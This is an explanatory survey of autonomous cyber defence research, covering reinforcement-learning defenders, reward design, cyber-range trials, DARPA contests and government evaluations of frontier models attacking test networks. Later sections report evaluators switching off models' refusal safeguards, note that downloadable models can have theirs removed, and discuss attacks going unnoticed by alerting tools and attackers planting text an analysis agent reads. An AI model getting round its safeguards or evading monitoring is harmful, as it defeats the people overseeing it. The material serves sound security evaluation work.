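Most entrants trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy is a neural network that turns the 52 bits into a probability for each action. At first the agent chooses actions almost at random and plays badly. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from each observation. An action's advantage, A, is the reward that followed it minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicted a loss of 20 points and the agent lost only 12 after restoring the server, restoring had an advantage of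 8.

Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To keep the changes small, PPO adjusts the network to maximise the average of this quantity over many recorded steps:

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

Here r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" limits r to between 0.8 and 1.2. If the agent used to restore the server 10% of the time in this situation, raising that to 12% increases the quantity from 8 to 9.6, and raising it further adds nothing. One lucky episode therefore can't change the policy much. The agent plays more episodes with the adjusted policy, and the cycle repeats. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used these limits and trained each Challenge 2 agent for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 attacks of 100 steps each.

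### The entries that did best

The organisers tested each entry against three red agents. B-line has prior knowledge of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander explores the network, taking over every machine it can in one section before moving to the next. The third agent does nothing, which tests whether a defender responds needlessly. Almost every entry got a perfect score against it.

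Hierarchical entries generally did best. They contained several policies, each trained against a particular attacker, and a selector that identified which attacker was present. Ensembles, in which several policies vote on each action, came next, followed by single policies. Over 100 steps, the leading hierarchical entry lost about 14 points to B-line and 17 to Meander, while one single-policy PPO entry lost 17 and 23. A hierarchical design did not guarantee a good score, since another such entry lost 58 points to Meander. The leading entries also used different tactics: one mostly analysed machines and removed the attacker early, while others relied on decoys.

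The hierarchical design suits the competition better than it suits real defence, because the competition has only two active attackers and entrants could practise against both. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes the winner of the first challenge as having one policy for B-line, one for Meander and a third that only chose between them. If an intruder behaved like neither, the third policy would still have to choose one trained against a different attacker.

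### A team of defenders

Challenge 4, from 2024, has five blue agents, each of which sees and defends only part of a larger network. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025) present it in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as a test of whether teams of learning agents offer a robust, scalable defence. The simulation is also more realistic. Simulated staff use the network, and the team loses points when the staff cannot work. Some alerts are false positives, and some attacks raise no alert. Actions take time, and a restoration lasts five steps.

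Two entries with published code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have become the standard baselines. KEEP treats the network as a graph of connected machines, and H-MARL Expert divides the job among several policies. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran both and got average scores of −191 and −131, close to the published −194 and −130. An agent that does nothing scores about −6,600, so both agents had learned a great deal about defending this simulated network.

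Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, compared teams of language-model agents with teams of trained agents and with no defence. They used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and deliberately did not tune the prompt to the challenge. The models gave a reason for each action, and one weakness was easy to see when Castro and colleagues sorted 499 actions from one episode by these reasons. In one group of 101 actions, the agent noted that it was still setting up a decoy but ordered an analysis anyway.

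Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator silently discards any order to an agent that is still busy. KEEP and H-MARL check whether an agent is busy and wait, but the language models' prompt offered no option to wait, so the results partly reflect this difference. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so the experiment is a poor guide to how the two kinds of defender would compare now.

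### What a score is made of

Small differences in Challenge 4 scores mean little. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and the official test does not control that randomness. In their audit, Rice and colleagues ran the same KEEP policy repeatedly on the same 100 simulated attacks, and its average scores differed by up to 15 points. The top two entries on the leaderboard were less than 5 points apart. Training adds more variation. After repairing some faults in KEEP's training program, they trained KEEP from scratch three times and got scores from −190 to −317.

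The difference between the scores of KEEP and H-MARL is too large to be chance, but most of it comes from the simulator's one-point penalty for each restoration, which is missing from the challenge's published reward tables. KEEP ordered about 77 restorations per episode and H-MARL about 37, which accounts for 40 of the 51 points between them. An organisation that could restore machines cheaply might see little difference between the two defenders.

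Changing the attacker had a much larger effect. Rice and colleagues wrote a variant of the official red agent that chooses among the same actions with different probabilities. It gains full control faster, returns more often to machines it already controls and spends more of its time disrupting services. Against it, KEEP's loss rose from 187 points to 1,116, and H-MARL's from 136 to 843. They set the probabilities by hand and did not search for the most damaging ones, so a more damaging attacker probably exists.

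### Choosing the reward

Most simulators use dense rewards, which combine penalties and bonuses for many events. Sparse rewards depend on only one or two outcomes. Bates and colleagues compared the two in a faster version of Challenge 2 and in Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator in which an attacker spreads along a line of machines. They trained 25 agents for each reward in each setting and tested every agent on 1,000 episodes.

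To compare agents trained on different rewards, Bates and colleagues counted compromised machines, including those that the attacker takes and the defender recovers within the same step. If two machines are already compromised, and the attacker takes a third that the defender immediately restores, a normal reward counts two compromised machines, while the new score counts three.

The table gives the average number of compromised machines in Yawning Titan, across networks of 2 to 50 machines.

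| Reward during training | Compromised machines |
|---|---|
| +1 when no machine is compromised, −1 when all are | 2.0 |
| +1 when no machine is compromised | 2.7 |
| −1 for each compromised machine, plus charges for actions | 6.2 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.3 |
| −1 only when every machine is compromised | 10.3 |

The last reward failed because an agent gets no further signal to improve once it learns to prevent total defeat. Rewarding a clean network worked well partly because every episode starts with one, so the agent receives the reward immediately.

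These results also depend on the order in which the agents move. Simulators usually let the attacker act first and then the defender. With that order and 50 machines, the defender trained with the best reward limited the attacker to an average of 0.9 machines. When the order varied at random, so that the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row, the average rose to 18.

The best agents' behaviour would be intolerable on a real network because a computer would always be out of service while being restored. With the usual order of moves, agents trained on either of the two best rewards restored a machine on all 100 steps. This was the optimal policy because restoring carried no penalty.

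The evidence for sparse rewards in Challenge 2 is mixed. Agents rewarded for a clean network averaged 1.29 compromised machines, compared with 1.41 for agents trained on the standard reward, and were much better at keeping the attacker out of the servers. But in the worst 5% of tests they averaged 3.11 compromised machines, compared with 2.02, and they let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03. Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies, but these results do not support that conclusion for a factory owner whose main concern is avoiding shutdowns.

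The standard reward may also not have been tested fairly. Agents that Bates and colleagues trained on it restored about 86 machines in 100 steps. At one point per restoration, they would lose about 86 points from restoring alone, whereas most single-policy PPO entries in the original competition lost between 17 and 30 points in total against the same attacker. Bates and colleagues used default training settings, and better-tuned agents might have reversed such a small difference.

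### Networks of a different size or shape

An ordinary Challenge 2 agent can't run on a network with even one more machine, because its input would grow from 52 bits to 56 and its number of possible actions from 145 to 156. Changes that keep the size the same can also hurt performance, because each position in the input stands for a particular machine. According to *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026), by Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, Wolk and colleagues found that reordering the machines or altering their connections could make a trained defender much worse.

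Graph neural networks can handle computer networks of different sizes because they apply the same calculation to every machine and its connections. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) uses one in a design called TERLA, which condenses a network of any size into 70 numbers. The policy uses these numbers to choose one of five instructions, such as "re-image the most compromised host". A fixed rule then uses the alerts to decide which host is the most compromised.

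Dudman and Bull tested TERLA in Challenge 4, where the five blue agents defend segments of different sizes. A single TERLA agent, copied into all five positions, scored −2,048 on average. Five separately trained TERLA agents scored −2,773 and ordinary PPO agents scored −2,825, while the score with no defence was −6,650. The TERLA agents acted on 6% to 7% of steps, compared with about a third for PPO.

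The single agent probably did better because it could learn from attacks on all five segments, though it still scored far below KEEP and H-MARL. Dudman and Bull tested it on the same segments where it had trained, so the result does not show that it could defend an unfamiliar network. KEEP's graph design has had a harder test of this ability. Potteiger and colleagues cite a study in which its creators applied it to larger networks without losing performance.

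### Attackers with new methods

Potteiger and colleagues added two new attacker actions to Challenge 2. One floods a machine with traffic, which can distract the defender. The other is a stealthy exploit that the blue agent's monitoring detects 10% of the time, instead of the usual 95%. Nobody knew the best way to use these actions, so the researchers trained new red agents to find it.

The red agents learned little from the challenge's own reward because it provides little feedback before they reach a distant goal. Potteiger and colleagues replaced it with a behaviour tree, a structure that divides a task into stages and checks progress through them. The red agent earned rewards for flooding at least three machines when that action was available, then for reaching the servers, then the operational server, and finally for disrupting it repeatedly. Its success rate is the share of steps on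 which it disrupted that server. B-line and Meander scored zero against both defenders tested, the winner of Challenge 2 and a version of KEEP.

| Attacker's actions | Success against the challenge winner | Success against KEEP | Success against retrained KEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| With flooding | 61% | 43% | 0% |
| With stealthy exploit | 72% | 71% | 8% |
| With both | 67% | 63% | 0% |

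The first row casts the most doubt on the competition's results. The winning defender lost control of the operational server for most of the episode to an attacker that had better training but no new actions. Its perfect record had depended on facing B-line and Meander. KEEP resisted the attacker with the original actions but not those with new ones.

Retraining KEEP against the new attackers almost eliminated their success and only slightly weakened its defence against the old ones. However, Potteiger and colleagues tested each retrained defender only against the attacker it had trained on, along with B-line and Meander. They didn't train another attacker to look for weaknesses in the new policy, as an adaptive attacker would.

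Frazer-Nash Consultancy (2024) reported a test of this kind for a Challenge 2 defender, which measured exploitability by training a new attacker and comparing its payoff with that of the existing attacker. The new attacker's gain fell from 39.5 before the defender's training to −12.5 afterwards. True exploitability cannot be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current method, so the negative figure means only that the new attacker did not match the existing one.

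### Changing priorities after training

An organisation's priorities can change during an attack. A company that normally puts its factory first might decide to protect a customer database above almost everything else. Retraining the agent on a new reward would take too long. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, instead adjust the trained agent's choices while it runs.

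They added authentication, database and front-end servers to Challenge 2 and left them out of the agent's reward. A separate scoring rule favours actions that protect these servers, according to whether the operator's priority is confidentiality, integrity or availability. The system then mixes two sets of probabilities for the next action:

final probability = (1 − α) × trained policy's probability + α × scoring rule's probability

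The operator sets α between 0 and 1. If the trained policy assigns a 5% probability to restoring the database server and the scoring rule assigns 45%, setting α to 0.5 results in a probability of 25%. An adaptive version keeps α at 0 until an attacker harms one of the chosen servers, then switches it to 1.

On the basic network of 16 machines, an agent with no adjustment scored −588 on the challenge's reward and did nothing to protect the added servers. The table shows the results when confidentiality was the priority. Damage is a weighted measure of successful attacks on the added servers, so lower is better.

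| Method | Challenge reward | Damage to added servers |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −588 | 0.61 |
| α = 0.5 | −991 | 0.29 |
| α = 1 | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive | −970 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with a strong bonus for protecting the servers | −723 | 0.27 |
| Monitoring only | −3,199 | 0.61 |

All the adjustments roughly halved the damage, but setting α to 1 performed worse on the original objective than not defending the network at all. Retraining gave the best balance on this network.

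Mujtaba and colleagues argue that the comparison changes on larger networks, where retraining stops working. They trained separate agents for networks of 31, 46 and 61 machines. Their main evidence is an alignment score, the share of steps on which the agent chooses an action suited to the priority. The score stayed at 100% on every network with α at 1, but for agents retrained with availability as the priority, it fell from 89% on 16 machines to 6% on 46.

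The damage figures support this only in part. On 46 machines with confidentiality as the priority, retraining reduced damage about as much as the adaptive method did, with a slightly better reward. With availability as the priority, the retrained agents protected the added servers poorly, while the adaptive method reduced damage from 0.59 to 0.08. But its reward was about −11,200, worse than the −8,300 for monitoring alone. An operator using it would have protected the chosen servers by giving up the rest of the network. The adaptive method also responds only after an attacker has harmed a chosen server.

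### What the simulators leave out

Twenty-five specialists from universities, industry and government met online in November 2025 to discuss the faults of these simulators. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes their conclusions. These conclusions are expert opinion, but several of the experiments above support them.

An agent trained and tested on the same network can succeed by learning facts about that network. If the red agents are fixed, a defender can also succeed by learning how they behave. Hicks and colleagues expect such policies to be brittle, and the defeat of the Challenge 2 winner is a clear example of this.

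Many simulators also penalise disruption too lightly. Challenge 2 has no simulated staff, and restoring any machine loses the agent one point, whether it is a spare laptop or the factory's main server. An agent trained without realistic users may stop attacks by interfering with everyone's work. Challenge 4 improves on this by deducting points for the work that its simulated staff lose.

Simulated alerts are often unrealistic too. The workshop's participants complained of "magic" observations, which give the agent information that no monitoring tool could reliably supply. In Yawning Titan, for example, the agent is given direct knowledge of which machines are compromised. On a real network most alerts may be false, and an agent that has learned to act on every alert would restore many healthy machines.

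### Why researchers still use them

Researchers usually defend training in simulation by saying that an agent can't learn from thousands of attacks anywhere else. On the emulated network that Hammar and Stadler used for their stopping problem, each step took 30 seconds. At that speed, the 2.5 million steps that Bates and colleagues used to train one Challenge 2 agent would take more than two years, and they trained 25 agents for each reward. A live network would be worse, because the agent learns by making mistakes and someone would have to supply the attacks. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

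This is a good reason to train agents in simulators, but it doesn't make the agents' scores reliable evidence that they will protect a real network. Simulators are also an inexpensive way to find a defender's weaknesses. Potteiger and colleagues used only a simulator to show that an apparently perfect defender could fail, and any company could run the same kind of test before trying an agent on real machines.

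Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with a precise description of the network, the attackers and what counts as success. Developers should then build the smallest simulation that preserves the problem and check its behaviour against real software before enlarging it. The agent should see only what real monitoring tools would report, and its actions should take realistic amounts of time. Red agents should vary their methods and preferably learn alongside the defender. Simulated users should produce enough ordinary activity to interfere with detection.

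The researchers recommend testing agents over several independent training runs and using measures besides reward, such as which machines the attacker reached and how often. They also recommend sparse rewards, based largely on earlier work by some of the same researchers, though the Challenge 2 results support this less strongly than the Yawning Titan results do.

More realistic simulators are usually slower, so an agent gets less training for the same money. Hicks and colleagues suggest training in a fast simulator and checking that simulator against a more detailed one. They point to NASimEmu, which can run the same agent in a simple simulation and on virtual machines, so researchers can see whether an attack that works in the simulation also works against real software.

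## Trials on real machines and in contests

Researchers have tested few defensive agents outside simulators. On real machines, logs arrive late, commands fail, and ordinary software sets off alerts that simulator designers did not anticipate. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. They usually measure it in a cyber range, a network of real or virtual machines built for attack and defence exercises.

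In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues report the largest trial of this kind that they know of. All the earlier trials they found used fewer than ten machines. Iturbe and colleagues trained an agent with 13 kinds of response directly on a network of four machines and a measurement system. The attacker was the only user, so there was no ordinary work to disrupt. Le and colleagues used five machines, and Hughes, McLaughlin and Sezer used four. All these agents, like the ordinary Challenge 2 agents, depended on a fixed network.

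### Two hours on a Swedish test network

Nyberg and colleagues built a network of 37 virtual machines in Crate, a cyber range owned by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The network represented a fictional air delivery business, with servers for payroll, spare parts and maintenance records. Simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and visited internal websites. A simulated administrator occasionally connected to machines remotely and ran commands, as an intruder might.

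The attacker was Lore, a program that picks its own attack steps using a mix of machine learning and fixed rules. It started from a server that the defenders could not see or access. Unopposed, it needed about two hours to reach its goals, so each round lasted two hours. In its "Guided" setting, Lore targeted only machines on the fastest route to the payroll server. In its "Exploratory" setting, it chose targets more randomly and had more methods available.

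The defender could shut a machine down, or isolate it by having the firewall block traffic between it and other parts of the network. The defender had no command to reverse either measure, so a mistake lasted until the end of the round.

### From an alert to a command

Almost every machine ran Wazuh, open-source monitoring software that compares log entries with a list of rules and raises an alert when one matches. The agents could not use these alerts directly because their simulator represented attacks as steps, such as guessing a password or exploiting a software flaw on a particular machine. Nyberg and colleagues wrote a table by hand to translate the alerts into these steps. They ran Lore and the simulated staff for a week, looked at which rules had raised alerts, and matched those rules to 11 kinds of attack step.

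During a round, a connecting program checked Wazuh for new alerts every 30 seconds. If an alert suggested that someone was trying to exploit a flaw on the file server, the program added that attack step to a database, which also held the server's connections to accounts and networks and a rating of how much its availability mattered. The agent, a graph neural network, read the whole database and assigned a probability to waiting and to each possible action on each machine. If isolating the file server had the highest probability, the program sent the command to Wazuh, which added the necessary firewall rules.

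The agent received the type of each item in the database and the connections between items, but not their names, so it could run on a network of a different size without retraining. Removing some of three minor machines before a round did not significantly change any agent's results, but this was a mild test because none of the three was on Lore's Guided route.

The translation table included most of the alerts that appeared in the trial week, whatever had caused them, which favoured catching attacks over avoiding false positives. In rounds without an attacker, each attack step was falsely reported in an average of 1.7% of the 30-second intervals, or 3.3% when the simulated staff were working. At the higher rate, each step would be falsely reported about eight times in two hours.

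### What each defence cost

The designers of the business had rated every machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In each 30-second interval, a machine under Lore's control added the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings to the penalty. A machine that the defender had shut down added its availability rating, and an isolated machine added half its availability rating.

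An office computer was rated 2 for confidentiality and 5 each for integrity and availability. The penalty per interval was therefore 7 for losing one to Lore, 5 for shutting it down and 2.5 for isolating it. A needless shutdown at the start of a round would add a penalty of 1,200 (5 × 240) by the end.

Nyberg and colleagues tested two learned agents, both trained on 2 million simulated steps with different attackers, starting points and networks. One always received accurate alerts in training, while the other received false alerts 1% of the time and missed 1% of real attack steps. The researchers also tested a hand-written rule policy, which took action against any machine on which an attack step appeared, and a defender that did nothing. They ran 134 rounds in all, about 30 for each type of defender.

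Five people with experience analysing logs then did the same job, using Wazuh's dashboard and a web form that offered the same two commands. The table gives average costs while the simulated staff were working.

| Defender | Guided: intrusion | Guided: defence | Guided: total | Exploratory: intrusion | Exploratory: defence | Exploratory: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |
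| Learned agent, noisy training | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| Rule policy | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Learned agent, accurate training | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| No defence | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |

People had the lowest overall cost because they handled false positives better. Against the Guided attacker, their measures cost less than keeping one office computer off for the full two hours, while the rule policy's measures cost as much as keeping nearly seven off. However, Lore did more damage against people in that setting than against any of the automated defenders.

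The agent with noisy training beat the rule policy in both settings. The agent with accurate training did worse than the rule policy, so the abstract's claim that the learned agents defended more efficiently fits only one of them. The agent with accurate training could also act on machines connected to the one with the alert, which probably made each false positive more harmful. The better agent trained with a false-alert rate far below the 3.3% it encountered on the network, so more realistic training might improve it further.

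Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing cost less than using any of the agents and slightly less than the people's average, although one of the three people did better than doing nothing. Lore compromised few valuable machines in that setting, so there was little damage to prevent. Going by the averages in the table, intrusions would have to cost about 3.4 times as much before the better agent was worth using, while a 10% increase would be enough to justify using the people. Against the Exploratory attacker, the better agent would still be worth using if intrusions cost almost 30% less, but its results varied widely, and in some rounds it let Lore into the office computers.

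### How far the result extends

The trial used one network and one attack tool. The human averages are rough because only two people faced the Exploratory attacker and three faced the Guided one, and their individual totals ranged from 2,372 to 3,497. But the gap between the people and the agents is much larger than that range, so testing five other people would be unlikely to reverse the ranking.

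The trial's conditions also favoured the agents. The translation table came from watching Lore attack the same network, and another attacker might set off rules that are not in it. Lore did not study the defender or try to exploit its habits. Every round contained an attack, whereas most offices face none in a typical two-hour period, when any shutdown only does harm. Nyberg and colleagues think the approach is far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is sensitive to false alerts.

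Some of the trial's most useful findings came from things that went wrong. The first version of the isolation command also cut off the machine's alerts, so the agent could no longer monitor it. The simulated staff could originally switch machines on, and they kept restarting the ones the agent had shut down. Commands sometimes failed because Wazuh's queue was full, but the agent's database still recorded them as done.

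Lore was broken for several rounds. The researchers thought the defenders were blocking it, and discovered the fault only when they tried doing nothing in defence and still got an excellent score. After that, they ran Lore without a defender every day to confirm that its attacks still worked. Any trial that reports only how often a defender stopped the attack could contain the same error.

### A commercial product with its own responses

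Wazuh acts only on the rules and commands its operators give it, but leading commercial security products also respond on their own, using methods their vendors keep secret. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) built a laboratory of eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR to test language-model agents that adjust Defender's settings. They attacked the machines with NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing tool sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai.

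In early trials, Microsoft's automatic response locked user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero, an automated attacker, from stealing credentials and moving laterally. It did this on working machines without a person approving each step. Several attacks in a row produced almost no data. However, the software had an advantage because alerts left over from earlier attacks had already raised the machines' risk ratings. Prinos and Brush had to clear those alerts between runs to study the settings at all. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how the product would treat a new intruder, and the laboratory was not set up to measure how often it would lock out innocent staff.

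The automatic response also makes other experiments harder to interpret. If an agent turns on a new setting and the next attack fails, either the setting or Microsoft's software may have stopped it. Prinos and Brush found that the software's behaviour changed even during a test.

Other tests of commercial products have been less encouraging. Prinos and Brush cite a study by Karantzas and Patsakis, who ran four attack scenarios against eleven products and found that most of the products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks.

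### Contests in finding and repairing flaws

Contests give every entrant the same task and deadline, and usually an outside referee. In 2016, DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven computer systems worked without human help to find flaws in specially written programs, patch their own copies and attack their rivals' copies. The winner, Mayhem, then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacker convention and came last.

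Language models had changed the field by the time of DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which used real open-source software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the organisers of the final planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The seven teams' systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Systems in the semi-final a year earlier had found 37% and patched 25%.

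The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. According to the news site CyberScoop, they patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. How well a system patches planted flaws may therefore be a poor guide to how well it patches real ones, at least in C, though six flaws are too few to be sure.

Teams submitted a patch after 45 minutes on average. DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per task, but a task could be patching a flaw, proving that one existed or assessing a report. Total spending was $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, according to the organisers' AIxCC presentation. That is about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. The money also paid for the other findings and for seven teams to look for the same flaws, so a single system should cost less.

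These are impressive results for repairing software before an attack. The contest had no intruders, so it did not test whether the systems could recognise an attack in progress or decide how to respond.

### Agents attacking and defending at once

In an attack-and-defence contest, each team protects its own machine while trying to break into its opponent's identical one. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set language-model agents against each other in 23 such matches on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. The defender had full control of its own machine, while the attacker knew only the other machine's network address. Matches lasted 15 minutes.

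A team could score up to 300 points for capturing "flags" (hidden files that prove a break-in) and up to 200 for keeping its own services running. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, most often because neither side captured anything and both kept their services up. Only three of the 11 wins came from captured flags. Over the series, model use cost about $112 for one side and $82 for the other.

Whether attack or defence came out ahead depends on what counts as a successful defence. Across the 46 team results, the rates were:

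| Outcome | Share of team results |
|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services fully available | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

The first two rates differ by more than chance would easily explain. Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between the attackers' rate and either of the stricter measures of defence, and they present this as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers. This evidence is thin, because a real difference could easily go unnoticed with 46 results and the rates don't measure comparable achievements. An attacker needs only one way in, so a defender who patches one flaw and leaves another open may have achieved nothing. Under the strictest measure, a defender also gets credit when the opponent merely failed to find the flaw.

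The fall from 54.3% to 23.9% is more informative. In more than half of the cases where a defender patched something, the service was unavailable at some point, which is often enough to make a business hesitate to let an agent repair its servers unsupervised. Much stronger models have appeared since. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents.

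### Attackers on ranges without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses cyber ranges to measure attackers' skill. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small company. The attacker begins with access to the network, and the attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that these steps would take a human expert 20 hours.

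Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part rather than on the industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested later, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

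A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%, so the improvement from three successes to six could be luck. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated one attack 100 times with each agent. Success rates ranged from 25% to 85% across five models, and the survey warns against comparing models on single runs.

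The results from AISI's hardest range are too one-sided for luck to matter much. AISI built the range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and it took five months to design, build and secure. Earlier ranges had a deliberately planted route for the attacker to find, but this one had none and followed many recommended security practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run. These figures are from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

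| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching.

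Switching off safeguards matters less for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards themselves. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a downloadable Chinese model matched an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

A range without defenders can test whether a model can find a route through a network and follow it to the end, but not whether anyone would notice it. AISI pointed out that Mythos Preview faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. On such a range, a noisy method that fails five times and then works counts as a success, but in a company with a competent security operations centre, the first failure might end the attack. A model told to avoid alerts might do better than this suggests, or it might become too slow or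 cautious to finish.

The times are difficult to interpret for the same reason. A median of 15.4 hours to take over the whole network may not give a security team enough time to step in, because the breakout time could be only a few minutes of that. The team's chances also depend on how soon the first useful alert appears among the false ones, and an idle test network has few false alerts.

AISI spent two weeks using agents running on several models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. A basic commercial alerting tool flagged none of the agents' activity. Searching for mistakes can look much like routine administration, so a full attack might have been easier to spot.

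### Adding active defenders

In April 2026 AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), by Alias Robotics, the University of Naples and a company that runs cyber ranges, is the closest published test. A language model attacked three sets of increasingly realistic networks and had little difficulty when nobody defended them. The researchers then added language-model defenders that strengthened the machines' security, watched for intrusions and responded to them as they happened.

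With the defenders present, the attacker succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time, depending on the scenario, and several configurations kept it out completely. Alias2-mini, a small specialised model that an organisation can run on its own computers, did as well as a leading model in several scenarios. In one complex company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster. If these results hold elsewhere, a hospital or a ministry could use such a defender without sending its logs to an outside company.

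The success rates combine two jobs, closing holes before the attacker arrives and stopping an intruder who is already inside. The first is ordinary hardening, which a careful administrator could do without hurry over several weeks. The second is harder, and the defender gets no chance to try it if the attacker never gets in. The success rates also leave out the work that the defenders interrupted. When the Swedish network had staff on it, these interruptions made up most of every automated defender's cost.

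## Language models tested on security analysts' work

Routine analyst work is less risky for a language model to do than defending a live network, because an agent that only reads alerts and searches logs can't cut anyone off from their computer. Security operations centres divide this work into tiers. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, which means closing each one or escalating it to more experienced analysts in tiers 2 and 3, who investigate it. Wrongly closing an alert is particularly dangerous, because nobody may look at it again.

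### One alert, from warning to response

Suppose an accountant's laptop runs a disguised script one evening and then connects to an address it has never used. A detection rule raises an alert. The tier-1 analyst looks up whose laptop it is and searches the logs for what started the script. If the accountant had just opened an attachment from an unknown sender, this is probably an attack. If forty other laptops ran the same script that evening, the IT department probably installed something, and a phone call would confirm it. The analyst writes the reasons in a ticket, then closes the alert or escalates it to someone who can isolate the laptop.

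A language-model agent goes through much the same steps. It starts with the alert, its instructions and a list of searches it may run. The model writes a query, and ordinary software runs it on the log database and returns the results as text. The first hypothesis might be that the script came from a malicious email. In that case, the mail log should show an attachment arriving shortly before the script ran, and few other laptops should have run it. The agent checks both, changes its hypothesis if the results don't fit, and writes a verdict citing the log entries it used. If the verdict is "malicious", the agent can propose isolating the laptop, and a separate program sends the command.

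The agent can do this at any hour and for many alerts at once, but it can use only the information someone has connected it to. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a 14-month study inside a large university's security operations centre, describes triage as a mixture of formal procedure and local knowledge about systems, users and recurring alerts. If the IT department announced the new script only at a meeting, the agent will not find the explanation in the logs. An attacker may also have written some of the text the agent reads.

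### Where a person can approve

Approving every search would take up the analyst's time and prevent little harm, since searches change nothing on the network. Approval is more useful at the later steps.

| What a person approves | Effect on time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every verdict, including closed alerts | Saves the searching but not the reading | People approve without checking |
| Only verdicts of "malicious" | Saves the most analyst time | Nobody sees a wrongly closed alert |
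| Only containment, beforehand | Analysis is fast, but the command waits | The intruder moves on during the wait |
| Containment, after the agent has done it | No wait | A mistake disrupts work until someone reverses it |

Suppose the intruder on the accountant's laptop needs 30 minutes to reach another machine. The agent proposes isolation after 5 minutes, but the analyst on call takes another 40 to approve it. The laptop goes offline 15 minutes too late, despite the agent's quick proposal.

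Letting the agent isolate the laptop first removes the wait and lowers the level of suspicion that justifies acting. In the earlier example, a needless isolation did 5 units of harm and the threshold for acting was 5%. If the 5 units stand for an eight-hour working day, and an analyst reverses any mistake within half an hour, a mistake does only about 0.3 units of harm and the threshold falls to about 0.3%.

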